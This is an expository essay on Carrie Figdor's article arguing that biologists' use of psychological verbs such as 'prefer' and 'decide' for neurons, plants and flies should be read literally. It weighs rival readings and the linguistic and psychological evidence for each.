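# Carrie Figdor's "On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates"

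## The question the article asks, and what scientists' reports can show

*On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (2014), by Carrie Figdor, is a philosophical article about how to read biologists when they write that neurons prefer, that plants and fruit flies decide, or that bacteria communicate linguistically. "Prefer" and "decide" are psychological predicates, words or phrases, usually verbs, that ascribe a psychological capacity or state. Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues that readers should by default take such sentences literally, and that the verbs keep the reference they have in sentences about people, meaning that they pick out the same capacities or activities.

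Figdor presented the argument in June 2013 at "What is Cognition?", a workshop in Bochum, Germany. The journal *Synthese* published the article online in 2014 and in print in November 2017, in an issue on cognition edited by Cameron Buckner and Ellen Fridland, who had also co-organised the workshop. Figdor's 2018 book, *Pieces of Mind*, makes a wider argument, and its subtitle is nearly the same as the article's title. Most of the published replies address the book.

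The article begins with pairs of sentences from research reports. Bertenthal wrote in 1993 that four-month-old infants prefer to look at moving displays that resemble a person walking rather than at random motion. Izhikevich wrote in 2007 that a resonator neuron prefers inputs whose frequencies resonate with its own subthreshold oscillations, the small voltage swings too weak to make it fire. Another pair concerns habituation, the fading of a response as a stimulus repeats. Infants who had habituated to a puppet jumping twice responded afresh when it jumped three times, and those habituated to three jumps responded afresh to two. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, habituate more slowly than amygdala neurons that respond to new sights typically do. Scientists have described cells in this way since at least 1962, when Hubel and Wiesel wrote of a cell in the visual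 cortex as "preferring a slit specific in width and orientation". In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported eight units in the rat hippocampus that appeared to have preferred spatial orientations. Figdor asks what justifies hesitating to apply such words to cells when nobody hesitates to apply them to infants.

### Why literal meaning comes before evidence

Philosophers who argue about animal minds usually ask what would justify saying that an animal has, for instance, beliefs. They start from a theory of belief and then look for evidence that dogs or apes satisfy it. Some hold that believing requires language, some deny it, and some think that believing something is just having certain dispositions. Figdor objects that they all model belief on the human case from the start. She instead asks a question about meaning, namely when a sentence that ascribes belief or preference is literal.

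Figdor takes that question first partly because people who hear that neurons prefer usually object that Izhikevich can't mean it literally, and rarely that he has too little evidence. The answer also affects what the evidence can show. If "prefers" is literal in the neuron report, recordings from neurons are data about preferring, just as the infants' behaviour is, but if it is a figure of speech, no quantity of recordings will teach anyone anything about preferring.

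Figdor thinks the humans-only conviction lies behind the reply. This is the assumption that only human cases of a psychological capacity, or very close approximations to them, are real cases. She finds it in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "fully fledged", which he reserves for the beliefs and decisions of whole persons. The conviction is about what the capacities are, but people tend to express it as a claim about words.

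Figdor's alternative is Anti-Exceptionalism, the view that common psychological verbs pick out the same capacities in humans and non-humans. She treats this as a default that evidence can overturn. When a biologist ascribes memory to a molecule or a neural circuit, her answer to whether it really has memory is an "empirically defeasible" yes. She says it might turn out that populations of neurons have preferences and single neurons do not, and she would count that as an ordinary correction. She also rejects panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is everywhere. She defends a literal reading of the uses that biologists have found reason for, not of every use, and leaves the case of artificial systems open in principle. Reviewers of her book *Pieces of Mind* stress the same limit. Smortchkova, for example, points out that an ascription can be literal and still be false.

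The limit explains why a paper about neurons and fruit flies spends most of its length on linguistics. Two referees objected that the study of words could hardly reveal which organisms have minds. Figdor agreed. She holds that scientists themselves report that neurons prefer certain inputs, and that "the linguistics is for my opponents", who had framed their objection as one about meaning. If her answer succeeds, it removes their objection but adds no evidence that a given neuron prefers a given input.

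### Four readings

García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, arranges the possible readings of a phrase like "the neuron prefers" as answers to a series of questions: whether it means anything, whether it is literal, and whether the verb picks out the same thing as it does for humans. On the Nonsense view, the phrase is meaningless. On the Metaphor view, it is meaningful but figurative. On the Technical view, it is literal but the verb picks out something else, perhaps a pattern of behaviour; *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary on Figdor's book, defends a position of this kind. Figdor answers yes to all the questions, and in the book she calls this semantic position Literalism.

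Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, argued for Nonsense in a 2003 book and defended it against Dennett and John Searle. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) start from the claim that a sentence must make sense before it can be true or explain anything. They hold that a psychological predicate gets its sense partly from the behaviour that counts as grounds for applying it. A small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look, so we can say she thinks it is there. No part of her brain can toddle, look, or be puzzled when there is no cat. They deny that this is behaviourism, since a person can be in pain and hide it. They require only that it make sense to describe the creature as behaving in ways that would show the pain.

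From this they derive the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of saying of a part what makes sense only when said of the whole. Saying that an aeroplane's engines fly would be such a mistake, because only the whole aeroplane flies. They allow exceptions for verbs of sensation, since a leg can hurt, but not for thinking, perceiving or wanting.

The part-whole argument, if it works, rules out ascribing psychological predicates to neurons and brain regions. It does not apply to fruit flies, plants or bacteria, which are whole organisms, so an objection to ascribing the predicates to them has to rest on the requirement about behaviour. Bennett and Hacker apply that requirement to whole animals when they say that ascribing thought to an oyster makes no sense, because nothing would count as an oyster behaving thoughtfully. But a fly approaches things, avoids them and turns back, so it is much less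 obvious that nothing could count as a fly deciding.

By "nonsense" Bennett and Hacker mean a breach of the rules for a word, not gibberish, so they can call Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries admirable while denying that anyone has found maps in the brain. The dispute is then about where the rules come from. Figdor follows the philosopher Mark Wilson in holding that words constantly come to apply to new things without anyone noticing. "Neuron" itself comes from a Greek word for plant fibres. In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of the book, she adds that neuroscientists who know of the criticism do not endorse it. That is weak evidence on its own, since Bennett and Hacker's thesis is that neuroscientists are confused. Her point about words is harder for them to answer. They concede that scientists may introduce new concepts, so they need some way to tell whether scientists have broken a rule or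 the rule has changed.

Searle resists the literal reading for a different reason. He doesn't object to putting mental states in the brain; by Bennett and Hacker's account, he insists that consciousness is a property of it. Figdor cites his contribution to *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (Bennett, Hacker and colleagues 2007) for the metaphor objection, and two of his wider views show how that objection can work. The first is his theory of metaphor. *Metaphor and fiction*, a chapter on his philosophy, illustrates it with a dinner guest who watches Sam eat and says "Sam is a pig". The words and the sentence keep their ordinary meaning, but the hearer notices that the guest presumably meant something else. The second is that only states that are conscious, or could become so, are intrinsically mental, according to a review of his essay collection *Consciousness and Language*. On these two views,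 "the neuron prefers" is literally false of the neuron, but the scientist who says it means something true, for instance that the neuron responds most strongly at a certain frequency.

Figdor thinks the Metaphor view is one of the weakest alternatives. Her main charge, made in a reply to a reader of *The Problem*, her blog post on the book, is that calling the uses metaphorical assumes without argument that the verb's meaning keeps it from being literal for non-humans. That seems fair against many of her critics. It is less fair to Searle, who did not invent his general theory of the mental to exclude neurons. She answers him better in a footnote to the article, where she says that someone may decide to call only conscious states mental, but that the disagreement may then be merely verbal. This leaves open whether preferring, whatever we call it, has to be conscious.

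*Does the Brain Think?* (2022) makes a further proposal, outside the four, that "brain" is the figurative word and the verb is literal. On this reading, when a scientist writes that the brain thinks, "brain" stands for the human being, much as "hands" stands for sailors. This suits sentences about whole brains rather well, but it does not help with Izhikevich's sentence, because no person prefers inputs at the frequency of a neuron's oscillations.

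### How much usage can show

The evidence so far consists of what scientists write. Figdor describes the pattern as persistent, because specialists have written this way for decades, and selective, because they choose only the psychological verbs that fit what they have found. The scientists in her examples write that cells prefer and habituate, but not that they covet. She excludes popular science, so Richard Dawkins's selfish genes, the example most readers think of, are not evidence for either side.

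The neuroscientists' reports also use "prefer" with no scare quotes and no "as it were", which impressed John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh who heard Figdor speak there in February 2014. Norton (2014) observed in *Neurons prefer* that writers generally signal a metaphor, and may even owe the reader a signal. He had expected an outrageous claim but began to agree with Figdor, though he was somewhat uneasy about what he had agreed to.

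This is decent evidence against the Metaphor view but close to worthless against the Technical view, because a settled technical term needs no flag among people who know it. Physicists write about the colour of quarks without scare quotes in peer-reviewed journals, year after year, and no one supposes that quarks have hues. A commenter named Wayne made much the same point under a blog post about the article, *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (Schwitzgebel, 2015). He wrote that the neuroscientists he knew meant by "preference" that a cell's firing rate peaks for certain values of a stimulus, and that they would show you the graph and drop the word if it caused trouble. That is one man's impression of his colleagues, but a community that used the word this way would publish sentences exactly like the ones Figdor quotes. Distinguishing it from a community that means "prefer" in the human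 sense takes another kind of evidence, which Figdor tries to supply with her tests for ambiguity.

Scientists also disagree more than the paired sentences suggest. Smortchkova points to ongoing disputes about whether animals have episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and whether infants who cannot yet speak can attribute mental states to others. If researchers argue over infants, it is hard to believe they have settled on a literal view of plants. Figdor notes that Trewavas, a defender of "plant neurobiology", accepts that the name is a metaphor because plants have no neurons. Figdor replies that the metaphor is in a noun, and that verbs behave differently.

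Figdor herself says that how people use a term does not determine how they should use it. A whole profession can misdescribe what it studies, so scientists' reports cannot establish that "prefers" correctly describes neurons, or even that its use is literal. But because competent people wrote these sentences as plain statements of results, the reports can shift the burden of argument to anyone who wants to read them otherwise.

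### Free will, feeling and the "mind package"

One reason people give for doubting that a neuron can prefer anything is that preferring involves other things, such as free will and feeling, that a neuron lacks. Figdor says that people often mention free will in conversation. One of her referees argued that reporting a person's preference commits us to much else about that person, whereas the neuron report is just "a colorful redescription of the observed behavior".

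Figdor grants that research could prove the objection right by showing that preferring depends on some further capacity that neurons lack. But she rejects settling the matter in advance by intuition, which can beg the question in two ways. It may assume that non-humans lack the further capacity, which is something to find out, or that nothing can prefer without it, when the nature of preferring is what is in dispute. If humans have free will and neurons don't, and this affects how humans prefer, we could coin a narrower verb for the human way of preferring, just as "pirouette" is narrower than "rotate" and doesn't apply to planets. Alternatively, researchers might find a deep similarity between the two cases, as chemists found the atomic structure behind the look of gold. They might also find both a difference and a similarity, and decide that the similarity matters more, as it does for the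 isotopes of oxygen, which differ but are all oxygen.

In his 2015 post, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested that the objection feels so strong because "prefer" is a psychological word, so a neuron with preferences would seem to have a mind. He doubted that sensitivity to semantics explained the reaction. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds*, calls the underlying picture the mind-package view, on which an entity either has the whole set (experiences, emotions, preferences, plans, some understanding of its surroundings, a sense of where its body ends), as a dog does, or has none of it, like a stone. *Against the mind package view of minds* (Schwitzgebel, 2020), the published version of his commentary, applies this to Figdor's cases. Tacit commitment to the mind-package view, it says, makes it seem absurd to ascribe preferences to something that lacks feelings.

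He has two arguments against the package. The first is that development and evolution are gradual. If the properties come only as a set, a fetus or infant must acquire them all at once, and there must be a similar break somewhere between jellyfish and dogs. Both are hard to believe. The second is that bacteria, plants and social groups process information in more complicated ways than we tend to suppose, and scientists who model them seem to need words like "memory", "decision" and "signaling", but a system that one of these words usefully describes may not fit the rest. Researchers might find it useful to ascribe memory to something and pointless to ascribe feelings to it.

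If that is right, the fact that neurons feel nothing does not settle whether they have preferences. But Schwitzgebel says there are pragmatic grounds for a broad view of preference *if* Figdor's picture of the living world is scientifically correct. In 2015 he wrote that he did not know whether the linguistic evidence would support her view of "prefer" in particular.

One can give up the idea that all mental properties occur together and still think that a few of them do. Brandon Towl raised this more modest objection in a comment on the 2015 post. He disclaimed any wish to keep minds special, but argued that a preference operates together with particular other states. His dog Toby prefers hamburger but will eat dog food and leave the meat on the counter, because he believes he will be corrected if he takes it. Towl could not see how to say something similar about a neuron. Schwitzgebel replied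 by comparing "prefer" with "crawl". Worms arguably crawl even though they have no legs, so the verb may refer to something less specific that legged and legless crawling share. He said that preferring might or might not be like that. The article suggests that mathematical models might capture what cases of preferring have in common, but it does not provide such a model.

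## Evidence from dictionaries, verb classes and ambiguity tests

If "prefer" is like "crawl", its meaning should contain little about who or what does the preferring. Figdor tests this by comparing "pirouette" with "rotate". Readers take "the earth pirouetted around the sun" as a metaphor because the verb's meaning restricts it to ballet dancers. "Rotate" has no such restriction. Figdor argues that psychological verbs would behave like "pirouette" if the humans-only conviction were true, but she thinks linguists' data show that many behave like "rotate".

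### Where "prefer" sits among verbs

Linguists call the relation between these two verbs troponymy. One verb is a troponym of another if it names a particular manner of doing what the other names, where "manner" includes speed, force, intensity and the kind of thing that acts. Pirouetting is a way of rotating, which is a way of turning, which is a way of moving. Munching is a way of eating, and coveting is a way of wanting. The two activities must also take up the same stretch of time. Anyone who snores is asleep, but "snore" isn't a troponym of "sleep", because a person may snore for only part of the time they are asleep.

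Chains of this kind are short. In WordNet, an electronic dictionary that arranges words by such relations, verb hierarchies rarely exceed four levels, while noun hierarchies can have 15 or more. Figdor places "pirouette" on the lowest of four levels, along with words from sport and skilled work such as "chamfer". Verbs at that level tend to be rarely used and to restrict which subjects they can take. If the humans-only conviction is right, psychological verbs should therefore be mostly at the lowest level, be rare, and sound metaphorical when the subject isn't human.

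Figdor checks this against "prefer", which has four senses in WordNet. The most frequent is to like better, which is a way of liking. The next, nearly as frequent, is to opt between alternatives, which is a way of choosing. Only the two rare senses, favouring one person over another and, in law, giving one creditor priority, involve human social relations. WordNet's links lead from "like" and "choose" to verbs such as "want", "see" and "identify" without any explicit restriction to humans. Figdor thinks this neutrality explains why the reports about infants and about neurons seem to be on a par.

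That is good evidence that "prefer" does not contain "human" in the way that "pirouette" contains "dancer". But it concerns one verb, and we can't infer from the shallowness of verb hierarchies alone where the psychological verbs fall in them. Troponymy also has a consequence that helps Figdor's opponents. If preferring is a way of liking, then whatever prefers also likes, just as whatever pirouettes also rotates. On the most frequent sense of "prefer", Izhikevich's sentence then implies that the neuron likes certain inputs, and on the next most frequent sense, that it chooses them. Figdor may be happy to accept both implications, but a reader who is reluctant to say that a neuron likes anything is unlikely to be persuaded by the fact that the entry for "like" does not mention people.

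### Verb classes

Figdor's other body of data comes from the linguist Beth Levin, who in 1993 sorted 3,024 verbs into 48 broad and 192 fine classes. Levin sorted them by syntax, using 79 alternations, which are pairs of sentence patterns that some verbs allow and others don't. For example, one can say both "she broke the cup" and "the cup broke", but one can't say "the bread cut" alongside "she cut the bread". The idea is that verbs that allow the same patterns will also have similar meanings.

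Figdor expects that if psychological verbs applied only to humans, they would form their own classes, as the ballet verbs form a group under "rotate" and "rise". But Levin's classes mix them with other verbs. "Want" shares a subclass with "mark", and "think" and "believe" share one with "declare". VerbNet, a later expansion of Levin's scheme, puts "decide" and "communicate" in the same class as "correspond".

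Much of this mixing is irrelevant, because a class that includes both believing and declaring could still be a class of things that only people do. "Declare" may not be a psychological verb, but people do declare things, just as they anoint and decree, two verbs that Levin puts in a neighbouring subclass. Figdor also observes that Levin's verbs of psychological state include "startle" and "stimulate", which often take non-human arguments (nouns that fill a verb's slots). But these verbs have one slot for an experiencer and another for a stimulus, and the non-human is often the stimulus, like the noise in "The funny noise amused the children". Izhikevich's sentence puts the neuron in the experiencer's slot. "Experiencer" is a linguist's label for a role and need not imply that whatever fills it has experiences, but an opponent can fairly ask whether a neuron fills it. The verbs of perception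 support Figdor better, since Levin groups "see" with "detect" and "sense", and it doesn't sound metaphorical to say that instruments detect things.

Figdor anticipates the objection that the verbs in some subclasses belong together because only humans do what they describe. She accepts that this may be true of some verbs, perhaps "covet" and "idolise". But coveting is a way of wanting and idolising is a way of liking, and she asks whether only humans want and like things. Anyone who wants to draw the line at humans has to answer that question, and it isn't intuitively clear where the line should go.

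It is less clear how many philosophers want to draw the line at humans. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, finds little evidence that traditional theories of mind treat humans as exceptional. Functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles, notoriously allows that octopuses, Martians and even whole nations could share our mental states. Behaviourism identifies mental states with behaviour or dispositions to behave, and has never required the behaviour to be human. A functionalist would expect "prefer" to pattern with "rotate" but could still deny that neurons prefer, on the ground that nothing in a single cell plays the right causal role. Towl's objection about his dog was of this sort. The data from WordNet and Levin count against restricting psychological predicates to humans, but they provide little evidence against restricting them to things with a certain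 internal organisation.

### What a missing pun can prove

A word can be used literally in two sentences and still refer to different things. Figdor's example is "cookie". A child can have a cookie stored in her backpack, and a computer can have a cookie stored on its hard drive. The first is food, and the second is a piece of code from a website. "Prefers" may be ambiguous in the same way, referring to a psychological capacity in infants and to a mathematically described pattern of behaviour in neurons.

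The zeugma test is a common way to look for such ambiguity. It joins the two sentences so that a single occurrence of the word serves both. If the result sounds like a pun, as in "John and his driver's license expired last Thursday", that suggests the word has two meanings. "The child and the computer each had a cookie stored away" has a somewhat similar effect. Figdor reports that the sentences about infants and neurons pass the test, both for "prefer" and for "habituate". A joined version such as "Infants prefer displays that resemble a person walking, and resonator neurons inputs that match their own oscillations" sounds odd, but not like a pun.

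Figdor also argues that writers usually mark such a large change of reference, at least at first, so the lack of scare quotes is the strongest evidence against a change in an early report like Hubel and Wiesel's. She adds that the charge of ambiguity contradicts the charge of metaphor, because people understand a metaphor by assuming that the word has kept its usual meaning. That is true, but an opponent needs only one of the two charges. Her more basic objection is that nobody has given an independent reason to think the reference changes at all, when verbs in general are so easily used with different kinds of subject.

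The zeugma test provides weaker evidence than Figdor takes it to. Viebahn (2018), in *Ambiguity and Zeugma*, argues that ambiguous expressions, especially philosophically contested ones, do not reliably produce the punning effect, so its absence is no meaningful evidence that a word is unambiguous. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, collects examples that seem to support this. They involve polysemy, in which one word has several related senses, as opposed to homonymy, in which unrelated meanings share a form, as with the two kinds of bank. "Lunch was delicious but took a long time" sounds fine, although "lunch" refers first to the food and then to the event. So does "She writes wittily but illegibly", where the word with two senses is a verb. Sometimes the same two senses of a word sound fine together in one sentence and odd in another. We can say that a school caught fire when celebrating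 its students' graduation, but it is strange to say that it caught fire when visiting the museum.

"Cookie" is also an easy case for the test because its two meanings are so far apart. Liu reports that in psycholinguistic experiments, unrelated meanings of a word inhibit one another, related senses often prime each other, and distantly related senses behave more like unrelated ones. If neuroscientists have a technical sense of "prefer", it is presumably close to the everyday sense, since they would have picked the word for the resemblance. The joined sentence would then probably sound acceptable even if Figdor is wrong.

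Some philosophers of language defend the test. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, argue that examples like the one about lunch refute it only if the word carries two senses at once, and whether it does is a theoretical question. On their view, "book" can mean the text throughout "The book on the shelf is a bestseller", because a text can itself be on a shelf by way of its copies. The word need not mean a physical copy for the shelf and a text for the sales. Collins (2023), in *Copredication as Illusion*, takes nearly the opposite view, that such sentences are incoherent and only seem to make sense. If he is right, whether a sentence sounds fine is a poor guide to how many senses it contains.

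Even Liebesman and Magidor's defence supports only part of what Figdor wants to show. They hold that an acceptable sentence shows at best that the word has one sense in that sentence, and that it may have others elsewhere. They add that this weaker result can still matter, because we learn something about causation if one sense of "cause" covers two supposedly different kinds of it. By the same reasoning, if the sentence about infants and neurons is acceptable, some sense of "prefer" covers both. This leaves open whether people use that sense when they say that a friend prefers tea.

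Figdor may not need "prefer" to have a single sense. In *Neurons prefer*, his account of her 2014 talk, Norton treats the verb's two uses as polysemous. He compares them to the uses of "flat" for a polished mirror and for Nebraska, and remarks that neurons don't consciously prefer in the way capuchin monkeys presumably do. In a footnote to her article, Figdor says that a word's related senses may share one reference. This position is coherent, but it also weakens the support she can draw from the zeugma test. The test detects differences in sense, so if senses can differ while the reference stays the same, a test sentence that sounded like a pun would not have refuted her.

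### The Technical view at its strongest

Schwitzgebel noted in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* that by late 2015 Figdor was giving less weight to the technical linguistics and more to how terms evolve in deference to scientists. The rival she then took most seriously was the Technical view, which she divides into two versions in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, another of her blog posts on the book. On the Technical-Behaviourist version, "decides" refers to a psychological capacity in people but only to a way of behaving in fruit flies. On the Exsanguinated Property version (the word means drained of blood), it refers in flies to a weakened relative of the human capacity, different enough to count as something else.

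Figdor asks the Technical-Behaviourist for a reason to treat flies and people differently that does not already assume that only people really have psychological capacities. Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, cannot provide one, because Dennett applies it to people too. Figdor does not object to behaviourism itself. If "decides" refers to a way of behaving in both humans and flies, then it has the same reference in both cases and Literalism is true.

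Wayne offered one possible reason in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post. He had said that neuroscientists mean only tuning by "preference", and he added that tuning involves information in the statistical sense, meaning that the cell's firing rate varies with some feature of the stimulus. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he held that this is not enough for the cell to represent anything, whereas preference in the psychological sense may well involve representation. This distinguishes representing something from merely correlating with it, so rats, and perhaps flies, could be grouped with people. Figdor could object that Wayne has assumed a disputed theory of preference. He would have to argue for that theory, but it does not assume that humans are special.

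Edouard Machery's commentary on the book, *What do plants and bacteria want?*, answers her challenge differently. Machery argues that most of the scientists' uses merely extend senses the verbs already had, which may be behaviourist. The everyday verb "prefer" plausibly has such a sense. Schwitzgebel found about 22,000 Google hits for "trees prefer", including the advice that ash trees prefer moist, well-draining soil, and one of his readers pointed out that chemists say atoms prefer to have eight electrons in the outer shell. The gardener means that ash trees grow best in such soil. If neuroscientists adopted a sense like this one, they did not change the verb's reference, so they had no need for scare quotes and do not have to give Figdor a motive for changing it.

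A sense like the gardener's can also apply to people. Figdor's own human example may be a case of it, since researchers commonly establish what an infant prefers by measuring how long it looks at each display. The infants and the neurons would then share a sense of "prefer", and the joined sentence would sound fine, but the shared sense would be thin. Smortchkova raises a related worry about the mathematical models in the book. She suggests that the concept scientists extend to non-humans may be a specialised one that already differs from the common-sense concept when they apply it to people.

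Figdor (2020), in *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, answers Machery and two other critics and concludes that literalism emerges stronger. Her remarks on behaviourism suggest one line of defence. If a thin sense covers both people and neurons, that is already sameness of reference, and Machery has to show that there is also a richer sense that does not apply to neurons. For "prefer" this does not look hard, because the most frequent sense in WordNet is to like better, and nobody supposes that the gardener is describing what ash trees like. "Decide" is a better case for Figdor, because it is much harder to think of an everyday, purely behavioural sense that biologists could simply have carried over to the fruit fly.

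Figdor objects that the Exsanguinated Property version needs three scales to line up. Words would have to run from full to attenuated meanings, capacities from full-blooded to weak, and living things from complex to simple, with humans at the top of each scale. She sees no reason to believe this unless one already assumes that the everyday, human associations of a word like "decide" determine what deciding is. She compares the view to saying that mantis shrimp vision is inferior to ours rather than just different. Her objection seems right as far as it goes, because something can be simpler than a human without its capacities being weaker versions of human ones.

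But a capacity can be different without being weaker. One reviewer of the book objected that Figdor overlooks the possibility that the verbs refer, in non-humans, to capacities that are fully cognitive and closely related to ours, but not the same. The objection is good because it keeps the difference in reference without the ranking that Figdor attacks. Figdor comes closest to answering it in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, where she says that the human visual system is exclusively human, just as the mantis shrimp's is exclusively the shrimp's, and that both animals really see. On this model, the related capacities are varieties of one capacity, and the verb refers to what they have in common.

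Vision is a favourable example, however. Bats use echoes to find out where things are, much as we use our eyes, and echolocation is no lesser a capacity than sight, but it isn't sight. Figdor can say that seeing and echolocating are both ways of perceiving, as pirouetting and spinning are both ways of rotating, but then she has to show that "prefer" is a general verb like "perceive" rather than a more specific one like "see". WordNet classes it as a way of liking or of choosing, which does not settle the question.

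García Rodríguez gives Figdor some support by suggesting that psychological categories may have no core that all their members share, and that a member need only have some features from an open-ended list. Figdor wondered whether this was the Exsanguinated Property version again. In *Reply to Figdor*, García Rodríguez (2020) answers that an untypical member is no less a member. Blackcurrants are sharper than typical fruits such as apples, and cucumbers are not a dessert, but both are just as much fruits. In the same way, a neuron could be an untypical case of something that prefers, and the verb would keep its reference. He reports that Figdor accepts this picture and regards it as compatible with Literalism. But it also creates a difficulty for her, because the looser the conditions for belonging to the category, the harder it is to say what a neuron would have to lack before "prefers" referred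 to something else.

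## Evidence from experiments on how people sort and name activities

Whether "prefer" is a general verb like "perceive" or a specific one like "see" depends on how much people build into its meaning. After consulting dictionaries, Figdor looks to psychology for evidence on this. Her hypothesis, referential stability, is that common verbs typically keep the same reference when people apply them to new kinds of thing. A child, a bulldozer and a glacier can all push, and it seems natural to say they are doing the same thing. If most verbs behave like this, anyone who thinks that "prefer" changes its reference when the subject is a neuron has to explain why it is an exception. Figdor calls most of the evidence indirect, because psychologists have studied how people sort activities much less than how they sort objects.

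Some of the evidence comes from work on objects. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the features of things under broad names such as "tool" and narrower ones such as "saw". People listed many features for "saw", such as having teeth, but fewer for "tool", and many of those were about what tools do or are for, such as "make things". Figdor infers that broad categories often group objects by the activities they share, so the verbs for those activities must apply to very different objects.

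But these lists only show that people write down the same words for different objects, which we'd also expect if the meaning of "make" shifted slightly from one object to the next. Also, people make things with hammers and saws, so "make things" could appear under "tool" even if only people could make anything.

### Naming what people see

In 2008 Daniel Tranel and his colleagues reported a study in which people with and without brain damage named the activities in short film clips and pictures. Those without brain damage named the filmed activities correctly 90.8% of the time on average. A film-maker could illustrate some of the target verbs, such as "bend", "cut" and "push", with almost any object, but would have less choice with others, such as "parachute" and "tip-toe". Figdor takes the result to suggest that people readily name activities with verbs that are largely independent of the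 particular scene. But an average over all the verbs does not show whether "push" keeps its reference across subjects. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare pushing by different kinds of subject. Also, few of the verbs in the study were psychological.

Fiez and Tranel's earlier study, *Standardized stimuli and procedures for investigating the retrieval of lexical and conceptual knowledge* (1997), gives evidence of how specifically people name actions. In it, 64 students wrote down one word for each of 280 pictured actions. Figdor points out that 59 of them wrote "eating" for one picture, although English has more specific verbs such as "munch". When students did not give the expected name, 42% of their answers were broader terms, such as "cutting" for chopping, compared with 11% in an older study of pictured objects (Figdor's article gives 10%).

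The gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Broader terms made up 42% of the unexpected names for actions that Fiez and Tranel could classify, but they could classify only 48%, so broader terms were about a fifth of all the unexpected names for actions. Many of the other names reflected a different view of the same picture. For example, one student wrote "giving" and another wrote "taking". Fiez and Tranel connected the broader names with evidence that people agree less about how specifically to name an action than an object, which is a different claim from one about referential stability.

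Their choice of pictures also limits what the study can show about new kinds of subject. A person performs the action in 242 of the 280 items, an animal in 14 and an object in 24. They left out verbs that a still picture can't show, such as "speculate". They also chose pictures that drew at most three common answers, so they had partly selected for agreement. But one of their examples does support Figdor. Some people wrote "eating" for grazing, and nobody thinks a grazing animal eats only in a figurative sense.

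Thinking and knowing are harder to observe than eating. In a 2004 study by Jesse Snedeker and Lila Gleitman, people had to guess a missing verb. Given the scene, the nouns in the sentence, or both, they identified "think" and "know" only about 10% of the time. The figure rose to nearly 90% when they had the structure of the sentence, with nonsense in place of the main words, as in "Did er PILK with the ramermok?" for a question about playing with an elephant. Figdor argues that psychological verbs therefore fit the general pattern, since people can recognise them without information about a particular object or scene, using a sentence structure that may require an agent but not a human one.

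This evidence is about how people work out which verb a speaker used, which they could do even if the verb's reference varied with its subject. Sentence structure is also little help with Izhikevich's sentence. "The neuron prefers inputs" has the same structure as "the neuron receives inputs", so the grammar doesn't show whether the verb is psychological.

A footnote in Figdor's article has more direct evidence. Psychologists credit children of about four with the concept of belief when the children can say that a puppet believes something false. At that age children don't reliably know that puppets have no beliefs, and some think a puppet could have them by magic. So the meaning of "believe" doesn't rule out puppets the way the meaning of "pirouette" rules out planets. The children who appeal to magic also seem to mean by "believe" what they mean when they talk about people, since otherwise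 they wouldn't need the magic. This is a good example of referential stability, though it involves only one verb, and puppets are designed to look and talk like people.

### Word counts and the floating bottle

Rosch also proposed that categories form around prototypes, typical members that have many of the features common in the category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin, though both are fully birds. In 2011 the linguist Dušan Stamenković extended this idea to activities by comparing how often verbs occurred in a large collection of American English. He assumed that people use a verb more often if it names a more typical activity. Among verbs for turning, "turn" was the most frequent, followed by "spin" and "twist", and "twirl" and "coil" came last. Among verbs for wanting, "want" came first and "fancy" and "covet" last.

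More frequent verbs seem to carry less information. Nouns often show the opposite pattern; for example, "dog" is more frequent than "mammal" and carries more information. Figdor concludes that a typical activity needs fewer features than a typical object, and that an activity can differ more from the typical case and still belong to the category.

Figdor admits that the study had no objective measure of how much information a verb carries. It also did not control for verbs that have several senses or more occasions for use. These are serious problems for a verb like "turn", since people also turn down offers and turn forty. "Turn" and "want" may also name the whole class rather than a typical member, as "bird" does. She replies that the remaining verbs still differ in frequency. That is true, but "turn" and "want" were the clearest examples of frequent verbs that carry little information.

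Figdor's most general reason for expecting stability comes from two connected hypotheses about nouns and verbs proposed by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. According to the natural partitions hypothesis, nouns name things that already stand out from their surroundings, whereas what a verb names isn't marked off in advance. According to the relational relativity hypothesis, languages therefore differ in what their verbs include. In the English sentence "The bottle floated into the cave", the verb gives the manner of movement and "into" gives the direction. In the Spanish equivalent, "La botella entró a la cueva flotando", the verb gives the direction and "flotando" gives the manner. The nouns "bottle" and "botella" refer to the same thing without help from other words. Figdor infers that verbs tend to contain little information and rely on other words for the rest, which makes them easy to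 use with new subjects.

Some verbs, though, specify a good deal about who or what is involved in an activity. Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has one verb for eating soft things, another for crunchy things, and others for bread and for meat. A speaker can't literally use "lo", the verb for soft food, to describe someone eating a carrot. Figdor discusses this case and says that we can't take the softness out of "lo" any more than we can take the dancer out of "pirouette". So we can't tell from the general difference between nouns and verbs whether "prefer" is more like "eat" or more like "lo".

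Gentner's account also fits badly with Figdor's comparison between preferring and gold. Chemists could discover what gold is because people had been using the word for a substance with its own nature. But if, as Gentner holds, "there is no natural individuation for the referents of verbs", English speakers may partly settle what counts as preferring by what they include in the verb's meaning. There might then be no deeper fact, like the atomic structure of gold, about whether neurons and infants do the same thing. Figdor could reply that scientists sometimes discover the nature of an activity, as they did with photosynthesis, however languages divide things up. That seems right, but support for the comparison would then come from the science of preferring, not from Gentner's work on verbs.

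### When the noun changes the verb

Figdor cites another of Gentner's findings as an example of how flexible verb meanings are, and it seems to count against stability. People who read "The crowd was moved by his face" usually take "moved" in its emotional sense to suit "face", rather than taking "face" to mean something that could push a crowd along. Figdor's point that related senses can share one reference doesn't seem to apply here, since a face can move a crowd emotionally without physically moving it.

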